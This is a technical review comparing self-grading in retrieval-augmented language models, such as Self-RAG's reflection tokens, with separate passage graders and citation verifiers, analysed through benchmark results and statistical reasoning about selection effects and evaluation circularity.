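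Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested how well models check their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Each model first picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Phalod then asked the same model whether that answer was correct and took the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. Self-RAG also uses the probabilities of critique tokens, but its generator was trained to grade and has a passage to consult.

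Phalod measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. His baseline was the probability the model originally gave its chosen option.

On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the self-check raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.555 to 0.886. The results were much weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions:

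| Model | Baseline, TruthfulQA | Self-check, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 |

TinyLlama's self-check gave wrong answers higher confidence than correct ones more often than not. When Phalod reworded the prompt to present the task as an audit of the answer, the smaller Qwen model's score rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

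Shared mistakes would produce this pattern. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to choose it as the answer and then approve it, whereas a self-check may catch a slip in a science question. But the two tests differ in other ways, and Phalod doesn't treat the contrast as cleanly separating types of error. DeepSeek's self-check was also worse than the baseline on ARC-Challenge, which misconceptions don't explain well.

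These results apply only loosely to support tokens. A model checking a fact from memory can rely only on its own beliefs, while Self-RAG's generator can compare the sentence with a passage. For example, it correctly marked its own sentence about the banker Rory Tapner as contradictory. Shared mistakes in Self-RAG are therefore more likely to come from misreading a passage than from believing a common myth. To measure them, researchers could have the generator grade its own sentences and equally difficult ones from another model, then compare how many unsupported sentences it misses in each group.

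### Picking the best-graded candidate

Even a grader that seldom errs can approve many unsupported sentences if it gets enough chances. Suppose the document collection doesn't contain the answer, so all the candidates are unsupported, and each has an independent 5% chance of a wrong *fully supported* grade. The probability that at least one of k candidates gets that grade is

1 − 0.95^k

If the generator has a 5% chance of overrating the support for each candidate, independently of the others, the chance that it overrates at least one is 23% for five candidates and 40% for ten. Ten is realistic, because Self-RAG had ten passages for PopQA questions. Self-RAG favours candidates with high support scores, so it will often return an overrated one.

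This example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that grading errors are independent. All the candidates answer the same question, so the generator may misgrade them for the same reason. If it always misgraded either all of them or none, the probability would stay at 5% however many there were. The true figure is probably between 5% and the one calculated assuming independence.

Selection also changes how far a user can trust a *fully supported* grade. If a grader gives this grade to 90% of supported sentences and 5% of unsupported ones, about 95% of its *fully supported* grades will be correct in a test with equal numbers of both. With ten candidates of which only one is supported, the same grader will give, on average, 0.9 correct *fully supported* grades and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 wrong ones. A third of those grades are then wrong because there are nine unsupported sentences for every supported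 one.

The same problem affects the scores even when no grade is plainly wrong. Suppose ten candidates have equally good support, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average, so a program that picks the highest score tends to favor candidates that the generator overrated.

Picking sentences by grade can still improve the answers. Asai and colleagues found that giving more weight to the generator's support scores increased citation precision, as judged by a separate entailment model, so the scores contain information about which sentences are supported. But a selected sentence's score can overstate its support even when the sentence is better supported than the average candidate.

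The human check includes the effect of selection, because the annotators judged sentences that the program had selected. Selection therefore didn't push the accuracy of the support tokens far below 90% on PopQA, where most of the outputs had support. The risk is greater for questions whose answers are missing from the collection, because every candidate is then a chance for a mistake. Testing this would require people to check the selected sentences for such questions as the number of passages rises.

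## Is a separate model better at grading retrieved passages?

A separate model is sometimes better at grading passages, though web search explains part of the advantage. CRAG, a 2024 system in which a small separate model grades the passages, beat Self-RAG on questions about obscure subjects but wrote less accurate biographies. Later experiments suggest that a grader's training and strength matter more than whether it also writes the answer.

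### How CRAG grades passages

In CRAG, a separate model grades the passages before the generator writes anything. Yan and colleagues built this evaluator from T5-large, an older Google language model with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as the smaller Self-RAG generator. The evaluator reads the question with one passage at a time, usually for ten passages, and scores each passage's relevance from −1 to 1.

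The program compares the scores with an upper and a lower threshold, then takes one of three actions:

- *Correct*: at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The program refines the passages and uses the result.
- *Incorrect*: every passage scores below the lower threshold. The program discards them all and searches the web.
- *Ambiguous*: anything in between. The program combines the refined passages with web results.

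For PopQA, the thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99. If the best of ten passages scores 0.7, the action is *correct*, and if the best scores −0.3, it is *ambiguous*. The program relies on the web alone only when the evaluator rates all ten passages as almost certainly irrelevant. Yan and colleagues set different thresholds for other tests, such as 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies. They say they chose the thresholds empirically but don't specify which data they used.

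To refine the passages, the program splits them into strips of a few sentences, and the evaluator scores each strip against the question. The program drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most five of the rest and joins them in order. For a question about someone's occupation, it might keep the strip about their career and drop the one about their childhood.

For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to at most three keywords. "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". The program then searches Google, prioritizes Wikipedia pages, and uses the evaluator again to select paragraphs.

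The generator then answers from the selected text. CRAG has no equivalent of the support token, so nothing checks whether the answer follows from that text.

### CRAG and Self-RAG on the same model

Yan and colleagues tested four systems with the trained Self-RAG 7B model as the generator. Plain RAG and CRAG use this model as an ordinary language model. Self-CRAG gives CRAG's refined passages and web results to Self-RAG, which grades them with its reflection tokens.

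| System | PopQA | Biographies (FactScore) | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| CRAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Self-CRAG | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

CRAG beat Self-RAG by 4.9 points on PopQA but trailed it by 7.1 points on biographies. CRAG's lead on ARC-Challenge was only about 15 questions.

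The two methods seem to help in different ways. Adding CRAG's corrections to Self-RAG raised its PopQA score by 6.9 points and its biography score by 5.0. Adding the reflection tokens to CRAG raised its PopQA score by only 2.0 points but its biography score by 12.1, and slightly lowered the other two scores. Biographies probably gained more from the tokens because they have many sentences, and Self-RAG can choose a new passage and a new candidate for each one, whereas CRAG selects its evidence once, before the generator starts writing.

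CRAG could also search the web, which gave it information that Self-RAG lacked. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of this on PopQA by giving web results to the other systems too. Plain RAG rose from 52.8 to 53.8 and Self-RAG from 54.9 to 57.9, which cut CRAG's lead over Self-RAG to 1.9 points. With 1,399 questions, the margin of error on such a difference is nearly 4 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

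The control may also have put Self-RAG at a disadvantage. The control's score matches that of Self-CRAG without the step that selects web paragraphs, as it does with the other generator Yan and colleagues tested. The matching scores may come from the same runs, in which case Self-RAG received unfiltered web pages.

### What the evaluator contributes

Yan and colleagues also changed or removed parts of CRAG. These are the PopQA scores with the Self-RAG model as generator:

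| Version of CRAG | PopQA |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 59.8 |
| Always combines refined passages with web results | 58.0 |
| Always refines the passages, never searches the web | 56.7 |
| Always replaces the passages with web results | 48.5 |
| Does not refine the retrieved passages | 54.2 |
| Does not select among web paragraphs | 58.6 |

The version that never searches the web gives the fairest comparison with Self-RAG, because both use the same retrieved passages. It scored 56.7, compared with 54.9 for Self-RAG. The 1.8-point lead could be chance, so the external grader did about as well as the reflection tokens here, or slightly better.

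Refining the passages added 5.6 points, while choosing between the three actions added only 1.8 over always combining both sources. The evaluator therefore helped mainly by removing unhelpful text from the passages, which Self-RAG can't do because its relevance token grades each passage as a whole. Judging the full set of retrieved passages mostly reduced the number of web searches.

### A generator that never learned the tokens

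When Yan and colleagues replaced the generator with an ordinary Llama 2 7B, plain RAG scored 50.5 on PopQA and CRAG scored 54.9, but Self-RAG scored 29.0. Self-RAG chooses its answer using the probabilities of the reflection tokens. An ordinary model hasn't been trained to make *relevant* more likely after a good passage than after a bad one, so the resulting scores mean very little.

This result shows that Self-RAG's tokens don't work in a model that wasn't trained to use them, but it isn't evidence of how well they work in a trained model. Yan and colleagues list Self-CRAG's 20-point lead over Self-RAG on this model among their main improvements, but most of that lead comes from running Self-RAG on a model that can't use its tokens.

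However, CRAG has a practical advantage because a developer can attach its evaluator to a newer or closed model without retraining that model, although the evaluator still needs training.

### How accurate are the grades?

Yan and colleagues tested how accurately the evaluator judged the PopQA retrieval results. It was right 84.3% of the time. ChatGPT was right 58.0% of the time with a simple prompt, 62.4% when asked to reason step by step, and 64.7% when given worked examples.

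The evaluator had an important advantage because it was trained on PopQA's other questions, about 12,900 of them. Yan and colleagues found a positive example for each question using the Wikipedia page that PopQA lists for the question's subject. Their negative examples were other retrieved passages. They acknowledge that the positive passages weren't always relevant. ChatGPT had no such training, and it was prompted to use a stricter standard, whether the document had the exact information needed to answer. If the test labels also depended on the page, ChatGPT would be marked wrong for correctly rejecting a passage from the right page that lacked the answer.

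*REAR* (2024) measured the accuracy of Self-RAG's relevance token, which Yan and colleagues did not. On four datasets, Self-RAG judged 10.7–35.7% of passages correctly. REAR, which adds an assessment module to Llama 2 7B, judged 59.4–80.8% correctly.

Random guessing between two labels would be right about half the time, so Self-RAG's errors must be mostly of one kind. It probably marked far too many passages as relevant. If 20% of the passages are relevant, a grader that accepts all of them is right only 20% of the time.

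These figures are far below the 90–95% in the human check of Self-RAG's output, but most passages in that sample were relevant. *REAR* may also use a narrower definition of relevance than Self-RAG.

Self-RAG ranked passages better than it labeled their relevance. The passage it used for its final answer was relevant in 38.7–64.5% of cases, compared with 53.3–75.0% for REAR. Self-RAG normally uses relevance as a score, not a filter, so its poor labels do less harm than one would expect from their accuracy.

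### A 2026 reproduction of CRAG

*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) reran CRAG with its original evaluator and a newer generator, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini. CRAG scored 54.4% on 1,385 PopQA questions, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG.

This modestly supports CRAG. Plain RAG received only the top retrieved passage, while CRAG could draw on strips from several, so part of the three-point gain may come from having more text. Yalavarthi ran each system once and gives no confidence intervals.

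The version that scored 54.4% also made no web searches. Adding Wikipedia searches lowered the overall score to 53.2%, although accuracy on *ambiguous* questions rose from 19.3% to 23.0%. (Yalavarthi reports this as a gain of 4.7 points, but the difference is 3.7.) That is about 14 more correct answers on the 379 ambiguous questions but about 17 fewer overall, so there must have been about 30 fewer correct answers on the other questions. The paper doesn't explain this loss.

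Accuracy on questions graded *correct* was 78.1%. Yalavarthi calls this a gain of 26.7 points over plain RAG, but plain RAG's 51.4% covers every question, including those for which the retriever found nothing useful. To measure the gain, he would have needed plain RAG's score on the same 754 questions.

On ARC-Challenge, the evaluator graded 88.3% of the questions *ambiguous*, probably partly because science questions differ from the questions about named subjects it was trained on. The thresholds may also have contributed, since Yalavarthi kept the ones for PopQA, which leave a wider range of scores in the *ambiguous* category than the 0.5 and −0.91 that Yan and colleagues used for this test. CRAG scored 85.2% and plain RAG 84.8%, a difference of about five questions. Phi-3-mini could probably have answered most of the questions without retrieval.

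### Does the evaluator only match names?

Yalavarthi used SHAP, which estimates how much each word raises or lowers a model's output. When the question about Henry Feilden's occupation was paired with the article about him, "Henry" added 0.150 to the relevance score and "occupation" added 0.109. When the question was paired with a passage about mitochondria, "Henry" lowered the score by 0.280.

The evaluator gave a low score to a passage with the correct facts for the question "Who directed Titanic?" The first part of the film's name lowered the score by 0.459, even though the name also appeared in the passage. Yalavarthi concludes that the evaluator mainly matches names and handles unfamiliar kinds of names badly.

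He examined only nine cases, so this is a hypothesis with some support. The evaluator's training makes it plausible. The positive examples came from the page about the question's subject, so checking for the subject's name would usually have given the right label. Training would then have done little to teach the evaluator to judge whether a passage answers the question.

The religion questions fit this explanation. The evaluator graded them *correct* more often than it chose either other action, but the system answered only two of the 40 correctly, compared with 85.8% of the questions about countries. An article about a person may match the name but never mention a religion. Other causes are possible, such as answers that named the right religion in words the scoring program didn't accept.

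A separate model can have the same weakness as the generator. Self-RAG accepted a passage about the book *Lying* for a question about *The Lie*, and an evaluator that relies on matching names could easily make the same mistake.

Newer graders also perform poorly on complicated requests. TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, included a relevance-judging task in 2025. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 sets of automated judgments. The best sets agreed with the human assessors on only 30–34% of judgments. TREC's requests ran to several sentences, whereas each PopQA question covers one fact about one subject.

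### One model can learn both tasks

*RankRAG* (2024) is the strongest evidence that the grader needn't be a separate model. Its researchers trained Llama 3 to rank passages as well as answer questions. The model first reads the question with each retrieved passage. The probability it gives to "True" is the passage's relevance score, much like the probability of Self-RAG's *relevant* token. The model then answers using the highest-scoring passages together.

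The table compares RankRAG with dedicated rerankers, which are models that reorder a retriever's results. Recall at 5 measures how often the top five passages include the evidence needed.

| Model that ranks the passages | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 74.9 | 69.6 | 47.5 |
| BGE reranker, 0.6B | 78.0 | 79.6 | 58.5 |
| RankLLaMA, 8B | 77.8 | 80.1 | 57.1 |
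| ChatQA-1.5, 8B | 68.2 | 67.3 | 37.4 |
| RankRAG, 8B | 80.3 | 81.6 | 57.6 |

RankRAG came first on Natural Questions and PopQA, and just behind BGE on HotpotQA. It used about 50,000 ranking examples, compared with 1.6 million for BGE, which had trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

ChatQA-1.5, a similar question-answering model trained without RankRAG's ranking examples, ranked passages worse than the retriever did. Being able to answer from passages evidently doesn't make a model good at ranking them. Self-RAG's generator was taught to judge relevance, but its training labels came from a critic that agreed with GPT-4 on only 80.2% of relevance judgments.

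RankRAG also benefited from its own rankings. Without reranking, its accuracy on PopQA fell from 64.1% to 59.0%.

### Stronger graders and better-suited passages

In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) had four models select useful passages from 20 search results, then tested every model with every selection. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 36.4% of the questions correctly with the passages it selected and 41.3% with those selected by Qwen3 32B, a stronger model. The gains on five other datasets were smaller, between 0.4 and 1.7 points.

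An outside grader can also lower scores. Qwen3 32B scored 46.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA when it selected the passages itself and 43.0% when Llama selected them. The grader's strength therefore mattered more than whether it also wrote the answer.

Judging passages together also helped. Llama's average accuracy was 59.5% when it judged all 20 at once, 58.6% with no selection, and 57.5% when it judged them one by one, as Self-RAG and CRAG do.

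In principle, grading by the generator has one advantage, because the most useful passages depend on what the model already knows and can understand. Zhang, Bi and colleagues define the usefulness of passage d to model L for question q as

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

where Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ∅ means that the model receives no passage. A passage is useful if the model answers correctly with it and wrongly without it.

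On Natural Questions, Llama scored 76.2% with the passages that met this definition for Llama, but only 64–66% with those that met it for one of the Qwen models. Some of this gap results from the selection method, since the researchers identified Llama's useful passages by checking that Llama answered correctly with them. Finding these passages also required the correct answers, which a working system doesn't have. None of the models could reliably identify the passages specifically useful to it, so in practice the stronger general judge usually did better.

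### Trained critics and changing conditions

A separate critic can also learn when to stop searching. Yang, Rao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing You Don't Know*, built SIM-RAG, in which a language model answers a question and explains its reasoning. A critic reads the question, the retrieved text, the answer and the explanation, then accepts the answer or calls for another search. The critic grades whether the evidence is sufficient for the answer, which is a broader task than the relevance token's.

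The critic learned from the system's attempts at practice questions with known answers. After each search, the system answered again, and a program labelled the attempt *accept* if the answer was correct and *reject* if not. The critic's training data therefore included the system's own mistakes, unlike Self-RAG's.

Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's answers were better judged by a 783-million-parameter critic or by GPT-4 itself. The results were similar on TriviaQA, but the critic did clearly better on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 accepted too many wrong answers. The critic had special training while GPT-4 had only a prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from training and how much from using a separate model.

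The critic could still be much better. On 500 HotpotQA questions, SIM-RAG answered about 30% correctly, compared with 47.2% when a program with access to the correct answers decided when to stop.

A trained critic may also fail when another part of the system changes. In *A Reproducibility Study of Metacognitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková (2026) added rerankers to SIM-RAG and to MetaRAG, which mainly prompts a model to criticise its own answer. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly on 500 HotpotQA questions.

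| System and generator | No reranker | BGE | RankGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-RAG, Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1 | 21.4 | 18.7 |
| MetaRAG, Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5 | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| SIM-RAG, GPT-3.5 | 42.2 | 41.6 | 41.2 |
| MetaRAG, GPT-3.5 | 34.2 | 38.8 | 40.1 |

With Llama, better-ordered passages halved SIM-RAG's score, whereas MetaRAG's improved. Iturra Bocaz and Galuščáková suggest that the critic had adapted to one retrieval setup and the rerankers changed its input too much. With GPT-3.5, the harm was smaller and less consistent. SIM-RAG's exact-match score on HotpotQA barely changed, but its F1 fell from 53.1 to 44.3 with BGE and to 47.5 with RankGPT. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, RankGPT lowered its exact-match score from 30.8 to 23.5, while BGE raised it to 36.3. The critic may have performed especially badly on the combination of Llama's answers and the new passages, or a software fault may have added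 to the drop with Llama.

MetaRAG also uses outside models, so the results don't show that self-criticism alone is more robust. A fine-tuned T5 model supplies a second answer for comparison, and an entailment model checks the evidence. Without a reranker, SIM-RAG performed better with both generators and needed fewer model calls. A developer who adds a trained critic would therefore need to retest it after changing the retriever, the reranker or the generator.

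## Is a separate verifier better at checking whether citations support claims?

A separate verifier is probably better than a generator that is simply prompted to check its own sentences. In the closest comparison so far, checking with an entailment model led to clearly better citations than the generator's own checks. Nobody appears to have run the more relevant test, which would score Self-RAG's trained support tokens and an outside verifier against the same human labels. Outside verifiers also make many mistakes. The best ones score about 80% on the main benchmark, and they often disagree about which sentences to reject.

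### Three kinds of verifier

Unlike CRAG's evaluator, a support verifier checks finished text, judging whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it.

Entailment models are the oldest kind of verifier. In *Self-MedRAG* (2026), a medical question-answering system, the entailment model compares one statement from the answer with each retrieved passage and outputs a label with a confidence score. The system keeps the passage with the highest entailment score as the statement's evidence. Entailment models range from a few hundred million parameters to TRUE's 11 billion, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

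Fact-checking models such as MiniCheck are trained more specifically for this task. Developers fine-tune a small language model on artificial examples, each pairing a document with a claim that it does or doesn't support. The model outputs a score for whether the document supports the whole claim, and 0.5 or more usually counts as support. Like Self-RAG's *no support*, a lower score can mean that the document contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. The largest MiniCheck model has 7 billion parameters.

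A developer can also prompt a large general model to act as a judge. The prompt contains the sentence, the passage and the permitted answers, and the model writes one of those answers. This needs no training, but each check costs more. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a cost of $8.93 per thousand claims for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities for this model, so a program receives a verdict without a score.

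They compared it with Jev, a "decision model" that picks from a list of permitted answers and returns a probability but writes no text. Jev cost less than five cents per thousand claims.

### Accuracy on human-labelled claims

The main test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven datasets of claims that people labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Its leaderboard averages balanced accuracy over the datasets, so guessing scores 50%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list the leading systems as of November 2026 alongside their own commercial product, which combines three models' answers. The table adds MiniCheck's results from *HalluGuard* (2025) and two averages from *ThinknCheck* (2026).

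| Verifier | Type | Average | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 75.9 | – | – |
| MiniCheck 7B | Fact-checking model | 77.4 | 84.0 | 59.2 |
| ThinknCheck 1B | Fact-checking model | 78.1 | – | – |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.7 | 87.0 | 59.9 |
| Nimble-v4-max 27B | Decision model | 79.5 | 90.5 | 60.4 |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5 | 87.8 | 60.0 |

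Verifiers' scores on the leaderboard have risen slowly. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports that MiniCheck 7B was one of the top two verifiers when it came out. The best systems of November 2026 are only about two points ahead of it. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the top few systems means little. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to expert-written questions, every leading system scores closer to guessing than to 75%.

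RAGTruth contains text that models wrote from supplied documents. People judged 15,102 of its test claims supported and 1,269 unsupported. GauntletScore accepted 84.9% of the supported claims and rejected 90.8% of the unsupported ones. Only about 0.9% of the claims it accepted lacked support, compared with 7.8% of all the claims. But it also rejected about 2,280 supported claims, along with about 1,150 unsupported ones, so roughly two out of three rejections were mistakes. This filtering greatly helps readers who see only the accepted claims, but an editor reviewing the rejected ones would spend much of their time on claims that were supported.

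Small verifiers can match large ones on familiar kinds of text. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared verifiers on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. A small version of MiniCheck was right 83.1% of the time, GPT-4o 84.3%, and a general 11-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt 80.3%.

Verifiers are less accurate on unfamiliar text. *ThinknCheck* reports that MiniCheck 7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0% on SciFact's scientific claims, the score a verifier would get by giving every claim the same label. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that the same model was right on 69.2% and 58.6% of claims in two financial datasets, and that further training on financial examples raised these figures to 75.6% and 62.6%. Self-RAG's critic had similar trouble with medical text, so a separate model doesn't by itself solve the problem of new subjects.

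### People disagree about support too

Some of the remaining error may be in the human labels. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages from 45 systems. Both used a scale of full, partial and no support, much like Self-RAG's. They gave the same grade to 56% of the pairs, but would have agreed on about 34% if each had assigned its grades at random in the same proportions.

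GPT-4o graded more leniently than the assessors, marking 18% of the pairs *no support* compared with their 35%. Partial support caused most of the disagreements. GPT-4o sometimes gave this grade when a sentence and a passage shared only a theme.

Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier grades. This person agreed with GPT-4o on about half and with the original assessor on about a third. Assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle of a passage or apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. A verifier's score therefore depends partly on whose labels count as correct, especially if it has to recognise partial support.

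### Equal scores can hide different mistakes

Do Rosario and Atef gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra's was 73.8%, but they disagreed on 15.2% of the claims. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra accepted 14.1%, so GPT-6 Astra would be better at stopping unsupported statements from reaching readers. Jev's balanced accuracy was nearly as high because it rejected fewer supported claims.

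In a combined setup, GPT-6 Astra checked only the claims for which Jev had low confidence in its answer. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and scored 74.1%. Sending GPT-6 Astra the same share of claims at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was little help in finding its mistakes.

Godbole and Jia found similar disagreement between MiniCheck 7B and GPT-4 Turbo, which had average scores of 77.4% and 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one model were rejected by both.

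All five verifiers in their study also relied heavily on wording shared with the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that took the largest share of their word pairs from the document. They also tended to reject supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. Self-RAG's mistakes are likely to be near copies of a passage with one wrong detail, so a separate verifier may miss many of the errors that the generator misses.

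Verifiers with short input limits split long documents into pieces and accept a claim if any one piece supports it. They can therefore reject a claim that combines facts from two distant paragraphs, even though the document as a whole supports it. Self-RAG's support token has the same weakness when a claim combines facts from two passages.

### VeriCite: the closest comparison

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares self-checking with outside checking. A generator first reads five passages and writes an answer with citations. TRUE, the entailment model from the ALCE benchmark, checks each statement against all the passages it cites, joined together, and the program deletes the statements that fail. The generator then picks out the useful passages and writes a separate answer from each, and TRUE checks those statements too. The generator merges the surviving statements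 into one answer and keeps their citations.

Qian and colleagues tried three verifiers on 200 randomly chosen ASQA questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator. The first verifier was TRUE. The second was Llama 3 8B itself, prompted to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the passage supported the statement. The third was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model.

| Verifier | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
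|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE (entailment model) | 36.9 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B (same model as the generator) | 35.8 | 76.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.0 | 82.8 | 75.9 | 79.2 |

Citation F1 was 7 points lower when Llama checked its own statements than when TRUE, an entailment model, checked them. Correctness was 1.1 points lower, which could easily be chance with 200 questions. Verification seems to matter little for correctness. On all 948 ASQA questions, removing verification lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left correctness at 41.6. Qian and colleagues recommend TRUE because it costs about as much to run as Llama 3 8B and far less than DeepSeek-R1.

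The experiment doesn't show why Llama did worse. It may have missed mistakes because they were its own, or it may just be a weak verifier. Testing another prompted model of about the same size would help distinguish these explanations. If that model did equally badly, weakness would be the more likely cause.

Prompted self-checking also differs from Self-RAG's support token. Llama 3 8B had no special training in grading support, whereas Self-RAG's generator learned to grade from the critic's labels. A "No" from Llama removed the statement, while Self-RAG normally uses its grades only to rank candidates. The VeriCite result therefore doesn't show that a trained token would do badly, though it might, because Self-RAG's training included no grades of the generator's own errors.

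### When the verifier also keeps the score

VeriCite's citation scores follow the rules of ALCE, which relies on TRUE. Qian and colleagues don't name the model they used to calculate their scores. If they used TRUE, the same model selected the statements and then scored the result.

A hypothetical example shows how this can exaggerate an improvement. Suppose that 70 out of 100 statements have support, and that the verifier accepts 90% of supported statements and 20% of unsupported ones. Filtering then keeps 63 supported statements and 6 unsupported ones. If the same verifier scores these 69 statements, all of them pass, including the 6 unsupported ones. The last row of the table assumes a different scorer with the same error rates, but whose mistakes are independent of the verifier's.

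| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that really have support | 70% | 91% |
| Score from the same verifier | 69% | 100% |
| Score from a different verifier | 69% | 84% |

The real improvement is 21 points. Measured with the same verifier that did the filtering, it appears to be 31, which overstates the filtered system's gain. Measured with an independent scorer, it appears to be only 15, because that scorer wrongly rejects some supported statements.

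VeriCite's scores stay below 100% because its generator rewrites the answer after the filtering. DeepSeek-R1 was not used to calculate the scores, yet it came within a point of TRUE on citation F1, which suggests that circularity explains only a small part of TRUE's advantage over Llama. TRUE's two-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 in citation recall is more doubtful.

Self-RAG's own citation scores are less exposed to this problem, because its support tokens come from GPT-4's labels and TRUE only scores the finished answers. A comparison on ALCE between Self-RAG and a system that filters with TRUE would therefore be biased towards the second system.

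Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the same risk in his own study. He tested systems that shorten retrieved passages before passing them to the generator. With a summariser similar to RECOMP, citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but only 0.12 against the original text. He used the same entailment model to find the original sentences behind each summary and to check whether they supported the answer, so a mistake in the first step could carry over into the second.

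Mody therefore rescored 100 of the ASQA questions with TRUE and got precisions of 0.78 and 0.13. When Mody also used TRUE to search for the original sentences, the second precision was 0.14. The gap isn't specific to one model, but two entailment models can make the same mistakes, and Mody had no human labels to check for this.

Scoring against human labels avoids the circularity. *R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) used an entailment model to help choose among 16 candidate verdicts on each claim from FEVER, a dataset with human labels. Accuracy was 84.7% with this selection and 76.2% without it. An outside verifier can evidently help choose between candidates, which is also what Self-RAG uses its support token for. But the study didn't test selection by the generator's own grades. It also lists identical figures for the entailment model alone and the unmodified language model, which suggests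 a reporting error and makes the results less certain.

### Eight judges on 624 citations

Large models cost more than small ones to use as citation judges but don't clearly grade better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in July 2026 on a long report covering 25 subjects. The researchers had deliberately put errors into about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. For each of 624 pairs of claims and sources, each model judged whether the cited page was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim.

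The F1 in this table combines precision and recall for the pairs that pass. Cost is relative to the cheapest judge.

| Judge | Relative cost | Relevance F1 | Support F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
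| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

The confidence intervals for support all overlap, so the test doesn't show that any judge is better than the rest on that task. Only about 115 of the pairs (18.4%) had support, so there are few examples for measuring how often judges accept good citations.

The judges were better at catching errors than at recognising support. They rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest edits and nearly all the claims with the most obvious edits. But they rejected 18% to 47% of the supported claims, depending on the judge.

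Six models first labeled every pair, and a person then reviewed all 1,248 decisions and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed. Seeing a model's grade can influence a reviewer. In the TREC study, assessors agreed with GPT-4o 72% of the time when they could see its grades and 56% when they couldn't, although the two groups covered different topics.

Two of the eight judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini, were also on the council that wrote the labels. Opus came first on support and GPT-5-mini on relevance. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap doesn't drive their findings. On the disputed pairs, however, Opus fell to 0.672 on support, while GPT-5.4-mini, which wasn't on the council, led with 0.780. Some of Opus's overall lead on support may therefore come from having helped write the labels. GPT-5-mini still led on relevance on the disputed pairs.

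All the claims came from one report with planted errors, so these rates may not apply to ordinary answers. The study supports only the conclusion that a judge that costs 20 or 50 times as much doesn't reliably check citations better.

### The same answers, 3% or 18% unsupported

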